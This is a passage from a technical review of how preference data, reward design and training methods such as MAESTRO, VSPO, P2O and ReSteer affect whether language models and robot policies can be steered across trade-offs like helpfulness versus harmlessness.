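| ProtoMotions, rewards | 0.316 | 0.454 | 0.285 | 1.61 | 0.847 |
| ProtoMotions, advantages | 0.109 | 0.232 | 0.108 | 2.16 | 0.811 |
| MimicKit, rewards | 0.238 | 0.510 | 0.402 | 1.27 | 0.924 |
| MimicKit, advantages | 0.298 | 0.485 | 0.350 | 1.39 | 0.937 |

In ProtoMotions, the intended response doubled when the rewards were combined first, but the side effects nearly tripled. In MimicKit, the difference in intended response was about as large as the variation between runs, and the hypervolume ranking reversed. Combining the objectives later reduced side effects in both systems.

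These measures need care when the objectives form a trade-off. Raising one weight lowers the others, so part of the "side effect" is what the user asked for. A policy that always gave the best of B's four responses would have a slope of +0.83 for helpfulness and −0.83 for harmlessness, so its selectivity would be only 1. Its rank accuracy over 15 settings would be 0.80, because several settings share a response and the formula counts ties as failures. With evenly spaced settings, the average slope depends only on the first and last scores. A policy that jumps from one extreme to the other gets the same value as one that moves smoothly between them, so the developer should inspect the whole curve.

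Huang and colleagues also argue that a policy unaffected by the weights would have a hypervolume of about 0.03 (0.5⁵), and that their higher values therefore show responsiveness. This assumes that such a policy scores about 0.5 on every objective. If it scored 0.8 on each, its hypervolume would be 0.33, higher than any in the table, so the slopes are much better evidence of responsiveness.

In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) separate side effects from errors in the size of the requested change. They asked language models to rewrite texts with specified changes in reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary diversity and length. Suppose a text starts at 0.4 for both difficulty and formality, and the user wants difficulty raised to 0.8 with no change in formality. The model returns a text with difficulty 0.7 and formality 0.6. Difficulty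 rose by 0.3 instead of the requested 0.4, so the miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Formality rose by 0.2, out of a total movement of √(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.36, so the side-effect score is 0.55.

Among models released up to 2025, larger ones generally had lower miscalibration, but side effects remained high, with a median score of 0.718 even for the best Llama model. Rewording the instructions did not help. Reinforcement learning on a simpler version with two attributes reduced the total error about as much as picking the best of 128 attempts, but side effects remained. For a helpfulness and harmlessness dial, this method would be most useful for qualities outside the trade-off, such as accuracy or length, which the user did not ask to change.

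### The worst-served weight

An average over the requested weightings of the objectives can hide one that the policy handles badly. Lee and colleagues therefore report the minimum scalarised return, which is the policy's lowest weighted score across those weightings, and the preference gap, which is the difference between its highest and lowest weighted scores. On BeaverTails, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the objectives, *MAESTRO* had a minimum of 0.760 and a gap of 1.161. The next-best minimum was 0.407, for *Bone Soups*, which averages the parameters of several trained models.

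*Panacea*, which builds the weights into the model's parameters, had the highest average weighted score on summaries. It also had the lowest minimum, −0.618, and the largest gap, 3.139. A developer who chose by the average alone would have picked the policy with the poorest results for its worst-off users.

Neither measure shows that a policy can be steered. Lee and colleagues warn that the gap can be small because the policy ignores the requested weight. A policy that always gave D's best response, at (0.80, 0.80), would have a gap of 0 and a minimum of 0.80. One that chose perfectly among B's responses would have a gap of 0.275 and a minimum of 0.675. As with candidate sets, a single good answer can serve users better than answers that follow the requested weight, so the developer needs both measures alongside the sweep.

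### What one comparison reveals about an annotator's priorities

Coverage should help training because it makes annotators' choices informative about the balance they want between objectives. A short calculation from the Bradley-Terry rule shows how much. The rule, which Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) describe in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* as the usual basis for training reward models, makes the probability of preferring one response to another a logistic function of the difference in their rewards.

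Suppose an annotator's reward for a response is its weighted score, with weight w on helpfulness, multiplied by a consistency β. A high β means that the annotator nearly always chooses the response with the better weighted score. For responses a and b, let Δh and Δs be a's advantage in helpfulness and harmlessness. The probability of choosing a is

p = σ(β[wΔh + (1 − w)Δs]).

The expression inside the logistic function changes by β(Δh − Δs) for each unit of w. The Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity, is then

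I = p(1 − p)β²(Δh − Δs)².

The difference Δh − Δs is twice the difference in trade-off position, so a pair of responses with the same position provides no information about w. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the annotator is equally likely to choose either response and close to 0 when the choice is almost certain.

The table applies the formula to the example sets. The values are calculations, not experimental results. They assume accurate scores, a known β, independent choices and an annotator who uses a weighted sum.

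| Pair | β = 5, w = 0.5 | β = 20, w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| A: (0.82, 0.52) and (0.78, 0.57) | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| B: (0.95, 0.20) and (0.20, 0.95) | 14.1 | 0.006 |
| B: (0.95, 0.20) and (0.80, 0.55) | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| D: (0.8, 0.8) and (0.2, 0.2) | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, one comparison of B's extreme responses gives roughly as much information about the weight as 278 comparisons of A's. After 100 comparisons, the standard error of the estimated weight would be about 0.03 with B's pair and 0.44 with A's. The weight lies between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.44 would make the estimate almost useless.

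The second case is a very consistent annotator who cares mostly about helpfulness. This annotator almost always chooses the reckless response over the timid one, but so does a consistent annotator with a weight of 0.7. We therefore learn almost nothing from the choice about how far above 0.7 the weight is, and even A's near-identical pair is more informative. The reckless and ordinary responses are much closer in value to this annotator, who picks the reckless one 88% of the time.

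A pair is generally most informative near the weight where its two responses tie. B's extreme responses tie at 0.5, while its neighbouring pairs tie at 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Intermediate responses therefore matter as well as extremes, especially when annotators are consistent. A set with only two opposite responses could have a wide range of position and still leave most of the scale poorly measured.

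The calculation also supports adding C's excellent answer to B, which lowered B's conflict rate and mean distance. C's answer ties with the reckless response at a weight of about 0.90. For the second annotator, the information from comparing these two responses would be 51.8, about five times the best value in the table.

If β is unknown, D becomes useful. Its responses differ by the same amount on both objectives, so the chance of choosing the better one depends on β and not on w. An annotator who picks the more helpful of B's two extremes 60% of the time might have a mild preference applied consistently or a stronger one applied inconsistently. A few comparisons from D would help distinguish these explanations.

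### Pooled judgements produce one compromise

The information is about one annotator's weight, so training can use it only if the data keep different annotators' choices separate. Suppose half the annotators have a weight of 0.8 and half have a weight of 0.2, all with β = 5. About 90% of the first group and 10% of the second would choose B's reckless response over the timid one. In the pooled data, each response wins half the time, so the reward model learns that they are equally good, even though every annotator thinks one is better than the other.

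Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this for training on weighted rewards. If a policy's output does not depend on the weight, then its average reward over many weights is the same as its reward at the average weight:

average over w of [w × h + (1 − w) × s] = w̄ × h + (1 − w̄) × s,

where w̄ is the mean weight, and h and s are the policy's average scores. Training on weights of 0.8 and 0.2 therefore has the same optimum as training on 0.5 alone.

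At that weight, B's coverage gives no advantage, because the best response scores 0.675 in both A and B. A policy trained on B would settle on one or both of the middle responses, so a user with a weight of 0.8 would get a score of 0.75 or 0.60 instead of the reckless response's 0.80. In other sets, better coverage can improve the compromise, for example by including C's answer, but pooled training still produces only one balance between the objectives.

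An ordinary reward model has the same limitation, since it gives a response one fixed score after training. Hong and colleagues remove this limitation by giving the reward model several example comparisons before it scores a new response. The examples show which qualities a particular user or group prefers. In their experiments, adding more examples raised accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, from 60.5% to 70.8%, and increased hypervolume by 4% on the test's conflicting safety subsets.

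This makes the judge adjustable, but the policy also needs an adjustable input. If developers trained a policy with one fixed set of examples in the reward model, the policy would learn the balance in those examples. If they varied the examples without indicating in the policy's input which ones applied, it would again learn an average.

### The policy needs an input for the requested balance

Steering prompts create a similar problem when developers delete them before training. The dataset may then contain a reckless answer and a timid answer to the same question, both marked as good. The policy can learn to give one of them, or each some of the time, but nothing in its input indicates when to give which.

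A user can still write "put safety first", and a model that follows instructions well may comply, but it has not been trained to connect that request to the right response. For that training, each example needs a record of the balance between objectives that its response serves. The record could be a preference weight, an annotator's identity, a description of the annotator's priorities or the steering prompt.

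*MAESTRO* writes the weights into the prompt, in a prefix such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each objective. Lee and colleagues found that removing the descriptions made the extremes of the front harder to reach. They also prompted a policy trained to balance harmlessness and helpfulness to balance humour and helpfulness instead, changing only the prefix. It covered most of the new front, with a range four to five times as wide as the model had before this training, given the same prompts. The policy had apparently learned something general about following stated weights.

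If a dataset stores a reward vector for every response, developers can create such examples without new annotations. They draw a weight at random, write it into the prompt, and label the response whose weighted score is higher as preferred. The policy can learn about the weight from these labels only if the preferred response changes as the weight goes from 0 to 1. In D it never changes, because the same response is better at every weight. In A, every change falls between w = 0.5 and w = 0.6, and the score differences are so small that they may be errors. In B, the changes are spread from w = 0.3 to w = 0.7.

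Lee and colleagues encountered this limit when trying to reproduce *MO-ODPO*, an earlier method that samples pairs from the current policy and labels them in this way. With Llama-2 7B, the front stayed collapsed, and further passes through the data moved it forward slightly without widening it. They point out that the front can widen only if the starting model already gives responses that differ on both objectives, since otherwise no weight changes the label. The original work obtained a wide front, but it used a larger model and trained all its parameters, so the cause is uncertain. Still, the explanation fits the calculation for A and D.

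A weight in the prompt is still no guarantee, as the maze policy that produced the same kind of route for every request showed.

### Responses that are unlikely without the steering prompt

Deleting a steering prompt also changes how likely the sampled response is. If every token in a 200-token response becomes 5% less likely without the prompt, the whole response becomes 0.95²⁰⁰ times as likely, or more than 28,000 times less likely. The model would then almost never give that response to the plain question.

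Training can leave such a response rare, because the optimum of the usual objective only multiplies each response's starting probability by an amount that depends on its reward. For a user with a weight of 0.8, the reckless response scores 0.80 and the ordinary one 0.75. If the reckless response starts out 10,000 times less likely than the ordinary one, strong training that multiplies its relative probability by 148 still leaves it only 1.5% as likely.

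DPO has a related weakness because it compares only the two responses in a pair. If both came from steering prompts, the policy can learn to favour one over the other and still give the ordinary answer, which was not in the pair.

Keeping the requested balance in the prompt reduces both problems. In *MAESTRO*, Lee and colleagues define the starting probabilities with the weights already in the prompt. A model that partly follows the request will give a suitable response a much higher starting probability, which training can then increase.

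### VSPO: steering through the model's activations

*VSPO* takes another approach to the mismatch, sampling with a steering vector at several strengths and updating the model without it. Zhang and colleagues reward each response for being correct and add an amount proportional to the steering strength that produced it. The strengths are symmetric around zero, so each group contains responses on both sides of the model's normal behaviour.

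Responses produced with the steering vector, even at the greatest strength used in training, were considerably more likely under the original model than those produced by prompting or rewriting. The difference was especially large for expert-style explanations, which are far from the model's usual style. Prompting Qwen3-4B for expert explanations also sometimes made its explanations more elementary.

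One of the comparison methods closely resembles steering prompts. It adds an instruction during sampling, then removes it and updates the model as if it had answered the plain question. The table shows how expert a judging model rated the trained models' explanations. Scores should rise when the target is expert style and fall when it is elementary style. MMLU-Pro is a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and MATH contains mathematics problems.

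| Training | MMLU-Pro, expert | MMLU-Pro, elementary | MATH, expert | MATH, elementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3 | 26.3 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| Ordinary samples with a style reward | 30.6 | 25.8 | 27.0 | 24.3 |
| Steering prompt, removed for the update | 30.5 | 26.1 | 39.8 | 20.1 |
| *VSPO* | 64.3 | 12.4 | 46.1 | 19.9 |

The removed prompt had little effect on MMLU-Pro but worked well on MATH, where it almost matched *VSPO* for elementary explanations, so the mismatch does not always prevent learning. *VSPO* also rewards stronger steering directly, which may explain part of its advantage.

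The benefit of varied samples is clearest in a test where the user's message pushed the model towards a wrong answer. The original model was right only 23.6% of the time, so many groups contained no correct response for GRPO to reinforce. Steering produced more independent reasoning, and accuracy rose to 64.2% after training. Similarly, if every response in a group strikes the same balance between objectives, GRPO cannot learn to prefer a different one.

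*VSPO* trains the model towards one end of the range. A model trained for expert explanations gives them by default and has not learned to switch to elementary ones on request. Zhang and colleagues' results show that a wide range of samples can help move a policy to a chosen point. To make the strength adjustable, developers would have to add the requested strength to the model's input and reward responses for matching it. *VSPO* also depends on finding a vector that captures the intended behaviour.

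### P2O: removing a helpful prompt before the update

In *P2O*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aimed to train models on mathematics problems that the models almost always fail. They searched for prompts that helped the model solve these problems, sampled solutions with those prompts, and then updated the model as if it had produced the solutions from the plain question, a step called context distillation. They tested the effect of keeping or removing the extra prompt during the update.

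The trained models were evaluated without the extra prompts. In one comparison with Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 65.2% with context distillation, 60.5% with ordinary GRPO, and 55.6% when the prompts stayed in place during the update. In the last case, the model had learned to solve the problems with help that was missing at test time.

This result supports removing a prompt when the aim is a permanent improvement. A steerable policy's behaviour, however, should depend on the request. The dependence that lowered accuracy in *P2O* is what a developer wants from such a policy, provided that users will supply the same kind of request later.

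Removing the prompt also made training less stable. To limit this, Lu and colleagues compare each token's probability under the plain question with its probability under the extra prompt, and exclude the token from the update if the ratio is below 0.01 or above 10. Without this filter, one run kept pace for most of training and then collapsed. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the filter raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points in all four settings. With the 4-billion-parameter model, its effect ranged from −1.2 to +2.3 points and averaged close to zero. The 65.2% above came from a version without the filter.

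The filter's limits matter as much as whether a filter is used. In one setting, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 61.3% accuracy without a filter, 64.0% with the standard limits, and 58.3% with much tighter limits of 0.8 to 1.2. Much of what the model needs to learn is probably in tokens that are somewhat unlikely without the prompt, so keeping only the familiar ones defeats the purpose of steering.

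A stronger outside model wrote prompts that scored higher when the search tested them, but prompts written by an earlier version of the model being trained led to higher final accuracy in all six comparisons. Lu and colleagues suggest that solutions closer to the policy's own way of reasoning are easier for it to learn from. Varying the prompts within a group of six solutions gave 65.2% accuracy, compared with 64.2% when all six used the same prompt, a small gain in accuracy rather than steerability.

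### Learning from the policy's own responses

Another remedy is to sample without the steering prompt. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a student model answers the plain question. A teacher model, which may be a frozen copy of the student, is given the same answer with the extra instructions in its context. At each token, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. The student therefore trains on its own text, including its mistakes, and still learns from the instructions.

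Ye and colleagues compared this with ordinary context distillation, in which the student learns from text the teacher wrote when given the instructions. On medical questions, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 59.4% before training, 71.0% with the ordinary method and 76.3% with theirs. On a safety classification task, the same model's scores with the two methods were almost equal, at 83.3% and 83.1%.

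The training measure favours responses to which the teacher assigns high probability and can neglect less common ones. If a developer distilled a "helpful" and a "safe" instruction into the same plain prompt, the student would have two conflicting targets and nothing in its prompt to distinguish them. The student's prompt would need to include a short request, such as a preference weight, while the teacher received the full steering instruction for that weight.

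## Experiments linking coverage in the data to steerability

An ideal test would train the same policy separately on each of many datasets whose responses are equally good but cover the trade-off to different degrees. Each policy would take the requested balance as input, and the test would measure how far the policy moves as the preference weights vary. None of the following experiments does all of this. Some are controlled, changing one factor and holding the others nearly fixed, but that factor is only loosely related to coverage within candidate sets. Some change coverage together with other factors, so their results are confounded. Others are only suggestive because they compare measurements from a few settings that differ in many ways.

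### Community Alignment (confounded)

The most direct evidence comes from *Community Alignment*, a preference dataset that Meta described in 2025. Zhang and colleagues studied two dimensions along which values differ around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. In a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, preferences varied widely on both. The English responses of 21 models were almost all secular and self-expressive, and they matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

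Coverage was the share of everyday prompts for which at least one of four responses expressed a given value. With ordinary sampling, coverage averaged 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values across models. Asking one model to write four responses with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%, although the instruction named neither value. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because one response of a given kind makes another of the same kind less likely.

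They then tested whether the wider sets helped training. The prompts came from PRISM, an existing preference dataset with many conversations about values, and the candidate responses came from three sources.

| Source of candidate responses | Win rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| One Llama model with 70 billion parameters, sampled independently at temperature 1 | Near 50% |
| 21 models, sampled independently at temperature 1 (the original PRISM responses) | Near 50% |
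| The same Llama model, asked for four responses with diverse values | About 70% to 90% |

A judging model based on GPT-4o labelled each comparison by choosing the response closer to a target value. On 120 comparisons that people had labelled, it was right 85.8% of the time for the secular–traditional dimension and 78.3% for the other. Zhang and colleagues used these labels to adapt two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, towards each of the four values. They tried four methods:

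- placing ten prompts and their preferred responses in the model's prompt as examples
- fine-tuning the model to imitate the preferred responses
- DPO
- GRPO, with a reward based on the judge's comparison of the model's response with one from the dataset

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge found the adapted model's response closer to the target value than the original model's, so 50% means no change. Sampling from 21 models did not solve the problem, because most of them have the same default values.

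Win rates also rose for secular and self-expression values, which ordinary samples already express most of the time, so a shortage of such responses can't explain why training had failed before. The ordinary sets lacked responses of the other kind for the judge to reject. If every response were equally likely to express traditional values, 15% coverage in sets of four would imply a 4% chance per response, and only about 8% of pairs would contrast a traditional response with a different one. The judge still had to choose a winner in the other 92%, so many of its labels probably reflected small differences in wording. This fits the earlier calculation that two responses at the same trade-off position give no information about an annotator's weight.

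However, the new instruction changed more than coverage. A model that writes four responses at once may make them shorter, or state their values more openly to set them apart. Either change could make the data easier to learn from. A cleaner experiment would generate several diverse sets of responses for each prompt and build two datasets from them, one that mixes values within each set and one with the same responses grouped by value.

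The GRPO result is also hard to attribute to contrast alone, because the dataset only supplied responses to compare with the policy's own samples. More varied comparison responses may have helped the judge separate good samples from bad ones, which is a different benefit from showing the policy a wider range of behaviour.

The same judge labelled the data and evaluated the results. Zhang and colleagues argue that this keeps the judge's errors the same across all three datasets, so the candidate responses are the main difference. This is reasonable for comparing the datasets, but people might not see the same change. If the judge relies on obvious cues, such as any mention of family or faith, a model could score well by learning those cues.

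The experiment also trained each fine-tuned model towards a single value, without an adjustable control. It shows that better data can move a model to any of four positions, but not that one model can move between them on request. The method that puts examples in the prompt is closer to a test of steerability, because only the examples change and the model's parameters stay the same. Diverse candidates improved that method too.

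The released dataset could support a better test. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators, with a median of 26 conversations per annotator, and at least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts. A developer could train a policy on this data that takes a description of an annotator's priorities as input, then check whether its responses change in the right direction for annotators left out of training.

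### ReSteer (confounded)

Robots can have a similar problem with one-sided data. A robot closing an oven may ignore a new instruction to put a bowl in the sink, although it can do both tasks separately. In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested three robot models on a simulated benchmark with ten tasks. All three completed more than 90% of the tasks when the instruction stayed the same, but they completed the new task in only 25% to 40% of trials when the instruction changed midway.

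Chen and colleagues attribute this to the training data. In most robot datasets, each demonstration has one instruction from start to finish. Once the robot is moving towards the oven, its position is enough to predict the next action, so the policy can learn to ignore the instruction. A language model could similarly learn to ignore a requested preference weight if every prompt in its training data had only one kind of response.

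They define steerability for a pair of tasks as the number of situations from which the robot can switch successfully in either direction, divided by the number from which it can complete at least one of the tasks. A version for language models could be the share of prompts for which the policy gives a suitable response at both ends of the trade-off. Unlike a plot of average scores, this would reveal a policy that is steerable on half its prompts and fixed on the rest.

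*ReSteer* adds training examples in which the same situation leads to different actions under different instructions. It takes a moment from one task and finds a nearby moment at the same stage of another task, such as just before the robot grasps an object. Then it generates a short movement between the two and continues with the second task. On a real robot, the success rate after a change of instruction was 73%, compared with 33% for a model fine-tuned only on ordinary demonstrations. Success on single tasks was slightly lower, at 85% compared with 90%. For the five switches that the paper lists separately, the average success rates are 84% and 40%, so the size of the gain depends on which trials are counted.

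These gains may not come from contrast alone, because the new method also adds data and shows the robot how to complete the second task. In simulation, a variant that supplied only the first few actions after each change of instruction improved steerability less than full examples did. Contrast at the moment of choice therefore seems useful but insufficient for long tasks.

Comparing datasets of equal size gives clearer evidence about where to add examples. Chen and colleagues generated robot movements for every pair of tasks, then trained on equally sized selections of them. One selection was random, and the other concentrated on situations where the instruction barely affected the robot's actions. The targeted selection improved steerability more consistently as the datasets grew. For a language model, this would mean collecting contrasting responses to prompts where the requested weight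 currently has no effect on the policy's responses.

### Variety in a robot's demonstrations (controlled)

The clearest experiment on variety in the training data also comes from robotics. In *PrefPI*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to carry a bowl to a stove, then used preference judgements to make it lift the bowl higher. They started from two policies, each trained on 100 demonstrations with an average lift height of 15 cm. The heights were spread evenly from 12.5 to 17.5 cm in one set and from 14 to 16 cm in the other, and everything else was the same.

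Their method, *PrefPI*, works in rounds. The robot performs the task 40 times, and the method selects the highest 40% of the successful attempts. It trains the policy to produce two kinds of behaviour, one based on the selected attempts and one based on all successful attempts so far. It then exaggerates the difference between them to produce the next round's behaviour. If p(x) is the probability of a movement x among all attempts and p⁺(x) is its probability among the selected ones, the new probability is ideally proportional to

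p(x) × [p⁺(x)/p(x)]ᵍ,

where g is the strength of the exaggeration. At g = 1, the policy imitates the selected attempts. The experiments used g = 5, which can push the policy beyond them.

The policy with more varied demonstrations reached about 24 cm and still completed the task more than 85% of the time. The other policy reached about 20 cm, and its success rate fell to about 50%. These figures are averages over three training runs.

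A wider spread of demonstrated heights may help by increasing the difference between selected and ordinary attempts. If the robot reproduced the demonstrated heights exactly, the highest 40% would average 1.5 cm above the centre in the wide set, but only 0.6 cm above it in the narrow one. The larger difference would give the method a clearer direction to exaggerate. Rho and colleagues suggest that a policy trained on more varied movements may also cope better with unfamiliar ones.

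Some of the advantage may come from the wide set's highest demonstration, which was 1.5 cm higher than the other set's. The final difference was about 4 cm. A third set with the same maximum but fewer intermediate heights would help separate the effect of maximum height from the effect of variety.

This is strong evidence that varied data can make a policy easier to shift. However, each policy learned to shift in one direction, not to lift higher or lower on request. Height is also much simpler to vary than the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, since a robot can lift a bowl to any height in a range without making the result better or worse.

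### One-sided labels on two-sided questions (controlled)

Contrast among the responses does not guarantee steerability. Dierking and colleagues trained models on questions that each listed two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural disagreement. The models always saw both ends of the trade-off, but the training label always favoured the same end. This training made the models harder to steer.

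They trained models towards each side of six cultural dimensions, giving twelve runs per model. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reward-based training all reduced steerability. With DPO and reward-based training, steerability fell more when the model was allowed to move further from its starting point. A question counted as steerable only if the model took each side when instructed to, so a model that always gave the trained answer would score 0% despite following half the instructions.

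Dierking and colleagues kept all questions about work and family out of the training data and used them for testing. The models became more one-sided on these questions too, so they seem to have learned a general preference for one side rather than answers to particular questions.

A follow-up experiment changed the labels instead of the answers. It started from Llama models that had lost almost all their steerability. Each new training prompt described one side of the disagreement and asked which of the two answers matched it. Training covered both sides, so the correct label depended on the description. After a small number of updates, steerability on held-out questions rose from near zero to more than 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained defaults. Some of the recovery may be due to the similar wording of the training prompts and steering instructions, but the improvement resembles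 the one in *ReSteer*, where the right action also depended on an instruction.

These experiments control the available answers and vary the training signal, so they test whether contrast is sufficient, not how much is necessary. They also used only multiple-choice questions for training. A team that collects well-spread candidate sets but always rewards the cautious response could expect a similar loss.

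Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep less-favoured perspectives in the model's ordinary responses. A developer chooses a target distribution, such as 50% for each side, and training penalises departures from it. For one prompt, the ideal probability of each perspective is proportional to

(its probability under ordinary training)¹⁻ᵃ × (its target probability)ᵃ,

where a runs from 0 to 1 and increases with the strength of the penalty. If ordinary training would give one side 1% of the time, a 50% target with a = 0.5 raises this to about 9%. The chance that a set of four independent samples contains that side then rises from 4% to 32%, which would help a team that uses the model to generate its next candidate sets.

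The practical version, stance-distribution matching, compares the target with the model's pooled responses to many prompts. A model could therefore meet a 50% target by taking one side on half the prompts and the other on the rest, leaving the candidate set for each prompt as narrow as before. In preliminary tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method moved the default views on one dimension closer to the target while training increased reward on another. The tests measured only how often each view appears by default, so they don't show whether the model can switch views on request.

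### The distribution of preference weights (controlled)

Training data can also cover the possible requests well or badly, regardless of the responses. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of this coverage with *MAESTRO*, their single policy that reads the preference weights in its prompt. They trained it on weights from three fixed distributions, one favouring the extremes, one uniform and one favouring the centre, and compared the resulting fronts. The share of weights below 0.1 or above 0.9 is about 41% in the first distribution, 20% in the second and 0.2% in the third.

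No distribution was best for both pairs of objectives. The one that favoured the centre gave the best front of the three for helpfulness and harmlessness in HH-RLHF, but the worst for helpfulness and humour, where the front collapsed. Training on more extreme weights restored much of that front. Lee and colleagues cite similar results for *MO-ODPO*, whose best distribution also differed between benchmarks.

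An average score can hide a loss on difficult requests. Suppose that 20% of requests are difficult. A policy that gains 0.1 on the other 80% but loses 0.1 on the difficult ones raises its average by 0.06, so training on the average would favour this change. It would do so as long as difficult requests made up less than half of the training distribution.

*MAESTRO* therefore changes the distribution of weights during training. It samples a small batch of responses at different weights, shifts the distribution towards weights with low weighted scores, and then trains the policy on a larger batch drawn from the new distribution. It replaces each score with a smoothed version of its rank in the batch so that the objective with the largest numbers doesn't dominate the shift. The resulting fronts matched or beat those from all three fixed distributions on both pairs of objectives.

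However, a low score does not always mean that a weight needs more training. If the best available responses were those in set B, a perfect policy would score 0.95 at the extremes and 0.675 at w = 0.5. The method would keep shifting training towards the centre even though the policy could not improve there. Comparing each weighted score with the best score attainable at that weight would avoid this, but developers rarely know the best attainable score.

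This experiment isolates the effect of the requested weights, because the policy, prompts and reward models stay the same. Like the earlier robotics experiment, where replacing all the original requests did severe damage, it is evidence that training should cover the range of requests well. It doesn't measure the effect of candidate sets collected in advance, because the policy generates its own responses during training.

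Tsoi and Dönmez provide suggestive evidence on how many weights a developer needs to train on. They trained separate models at weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 on helpfulness and harmlessness, then tried to cover the weights in between without more training. Averaging the parameters of the two nearest models came closer overall to a directly trained model than using the single nearest model did. The average difference was 1.11 on the helpfulness scale and 1.18 on the harmfulness scale. The models spanned about 10.7 points on the first scale and 15.6 on the second.

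Some of that difference may be noise. When the directly trained models are added to the family, helpfulness falls from 4.47 to 3.54 as the weight rises from 0.6 to 0.7, and from 5.80 to 4.75 as it rises from 0.8 to 0.9. These reversals are about as large as the average error from combining models, and each result comes from a single run.

### Conflict rate and score correlation as predictors (suggestive)

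In the same paper, published in September 2026, Tsoi and Dönmez asked whether developers can predict before training if two objectives will improve together or trade off. They trained one model per preference weight with MODPO on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, and always used helpfulness as the first objective.

The two predictors were the conflict rate in the training data and the correlation between scores on the two objectives in the reference model's responses. The reference model is the fine-tuned model from which *MODPO* starts. It answered 400 prompts once each, and a reward model scored the answers on both objectives.

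The formula behind *MODPO* suggests why conflict should matter. For each pair, let m be the second objective's score for the more helpful response minus its score for the other response. Let d be the policy's own learned margin in favour of the more helpful response. *MODPO* applies the usual DPO loss to z = [d − (1 − w)m]/w, which is equivalent to

d = wz + (1 − w)m.

The policy's margin is therefore a weighted mixture of m and z, where z is the preference it learns from the helpfulness label. Both terms favour the more helpful response if m is positive, but if m is negative, a low enough weight w can reverse the policy's preference.

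The table shows the predictors and results. The last column uses average scores after a change in how the models generated text.

| Second objective | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both objectives improved | After repetition control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 0.98 | 3% | All 5 | All 5 |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 0.91 | 7% | All 5 | All 5 |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 0.10 | 20% | 2 of 5 | All 5 |
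| HelpSteer: longer answers | −0.16 | 23% | 1 of 6 | All 6 |
| HelpSteer: shorter answers | 0.16 | 77% | None | None |
| *UltraFeedback*: honesty | 0.85 | 18% | None | All 5 |
| *UltraFeedback*: instruction-following | 0.88 | 16% | None | All 5 |
| *UltraFeedback*: truthfulness | 0.81 | 19% | None | None |

On HelpSteer, the predictors worked reasonably well. Correctness and coherence correlated highly with helpfulness and conflicted little with it, and both improved along with it at every weight. Helpfulness and shorter answers had the highest conflict rate and a clear trade-off. At w = 0.1, answers averaged 41 words and helpfulness fell from the reference model's 0.621 to 0.573. At w = 0.8, answers averaged 217 words and helpfulness rose to 0.696.

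The predictors failed on *UltraFeedback*. Its objectives had high correlations and fairly low conflict rates, yet every trained model scored below the reference model on the second objective. The models also produced long, repetitive text, with average lengths of up to 972 words. In some cases, more than 95% of responses repeated a sequence of four tokens.

To test whether this affected the scores, Tsoi and Dönmez generated new responses from the same models with a repetition penalty and a ban on repeated four-token sequences. Responses became less than half as long on average. HelpSteer scores barely changed, but average *UltraFeedback* scores rose by 0.137 for helpfulness and 0.125 for the second objectives. Honesty and instruction-following now improved together with helpfulness at every weight, although some gains in honesty were as small as 0.013.

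Much of the apparent conflict therefore came from repetition. The new responses also differed in wording and content, so the test cannot show whether they were better or merely suited the reward model, whose training data included both datasets. An independent evaluator would be needed to tell.

After the repetition control, a conflict-rate threshold anywhere between 23% and 77% would predict every result except truthfulness, or seven of the eight. But the threshold was chosen using these same results, and always predicting joint improvement would be right in six cases. No correlation threshold gets more than six right. Shorter answers have a higher correlation with helpfulness than complexity or longer answers do, yet of the three, only shorter answers trade off against it.

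How Tsoi and Dönmez measured correlation may be partly responsible. They took one response per prompt, so the correlation may reflect differences between prompts rather than trade-offs within candidate sets.

Similar conflict rates could also lead to different results. On HelpSteer correctness, the conflict rate was 2.2% with training examples limited to 512 tokens and 2.7% with a limit of 2,048. Both objectives improved at every weight with the longer limit, but with the shorter one, both average scores fell below the reference model's at weights of 0.6 and above. Dataset size and chance could both have contributed to this difference, because the shorter limit kept only about a third of the data and each model was trained only once.

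Tsoi and Dönmez also retrained the second objective's reward model on only the conflicting pairs or only the agreeing pairs. The average instruction-following score varied by 0.069 across the weights with conflicting pairs and by 0.016 with agreeing pairs. This is consistent with the *SIPO* experiments, in which less conflict generally narrowed the trained range while raising the front. But the two subsets also differ in size and content, which confounds the comparison. The models trained with conflicting pairs averaged 212 words per response at the lowest weight and 732 at a weight of 0.8, so their wider range of scores may mostly reflect this change in length.

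### Patterns across other tasks (suggestive)

Lee and colleagues found the link between little conflict and a short front in six comparisons. The reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness ranked 74% of response pairs in opposite orders, and those for helpfulness and humour did so for 62% to 64%. For summary quality and faithfulness, which had the short front, the figure was 56%, close to the 50% expected from unrelated scores.

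The conflict rate for helpfulness and shorter answers in HelpSteer, 77%, fits this pattern. When objectives are unrelated, a policy can often find responses that do well on both, so it needs to trade one for the other less. *Vector Policy Optimization* likewise showed little benefit when scores on different objectives rose and fell together. However, several of the six comparisons share datasets or reward models. The change of summary scorer also showed that the conflict rate alone is not enough to predict the length of the front.

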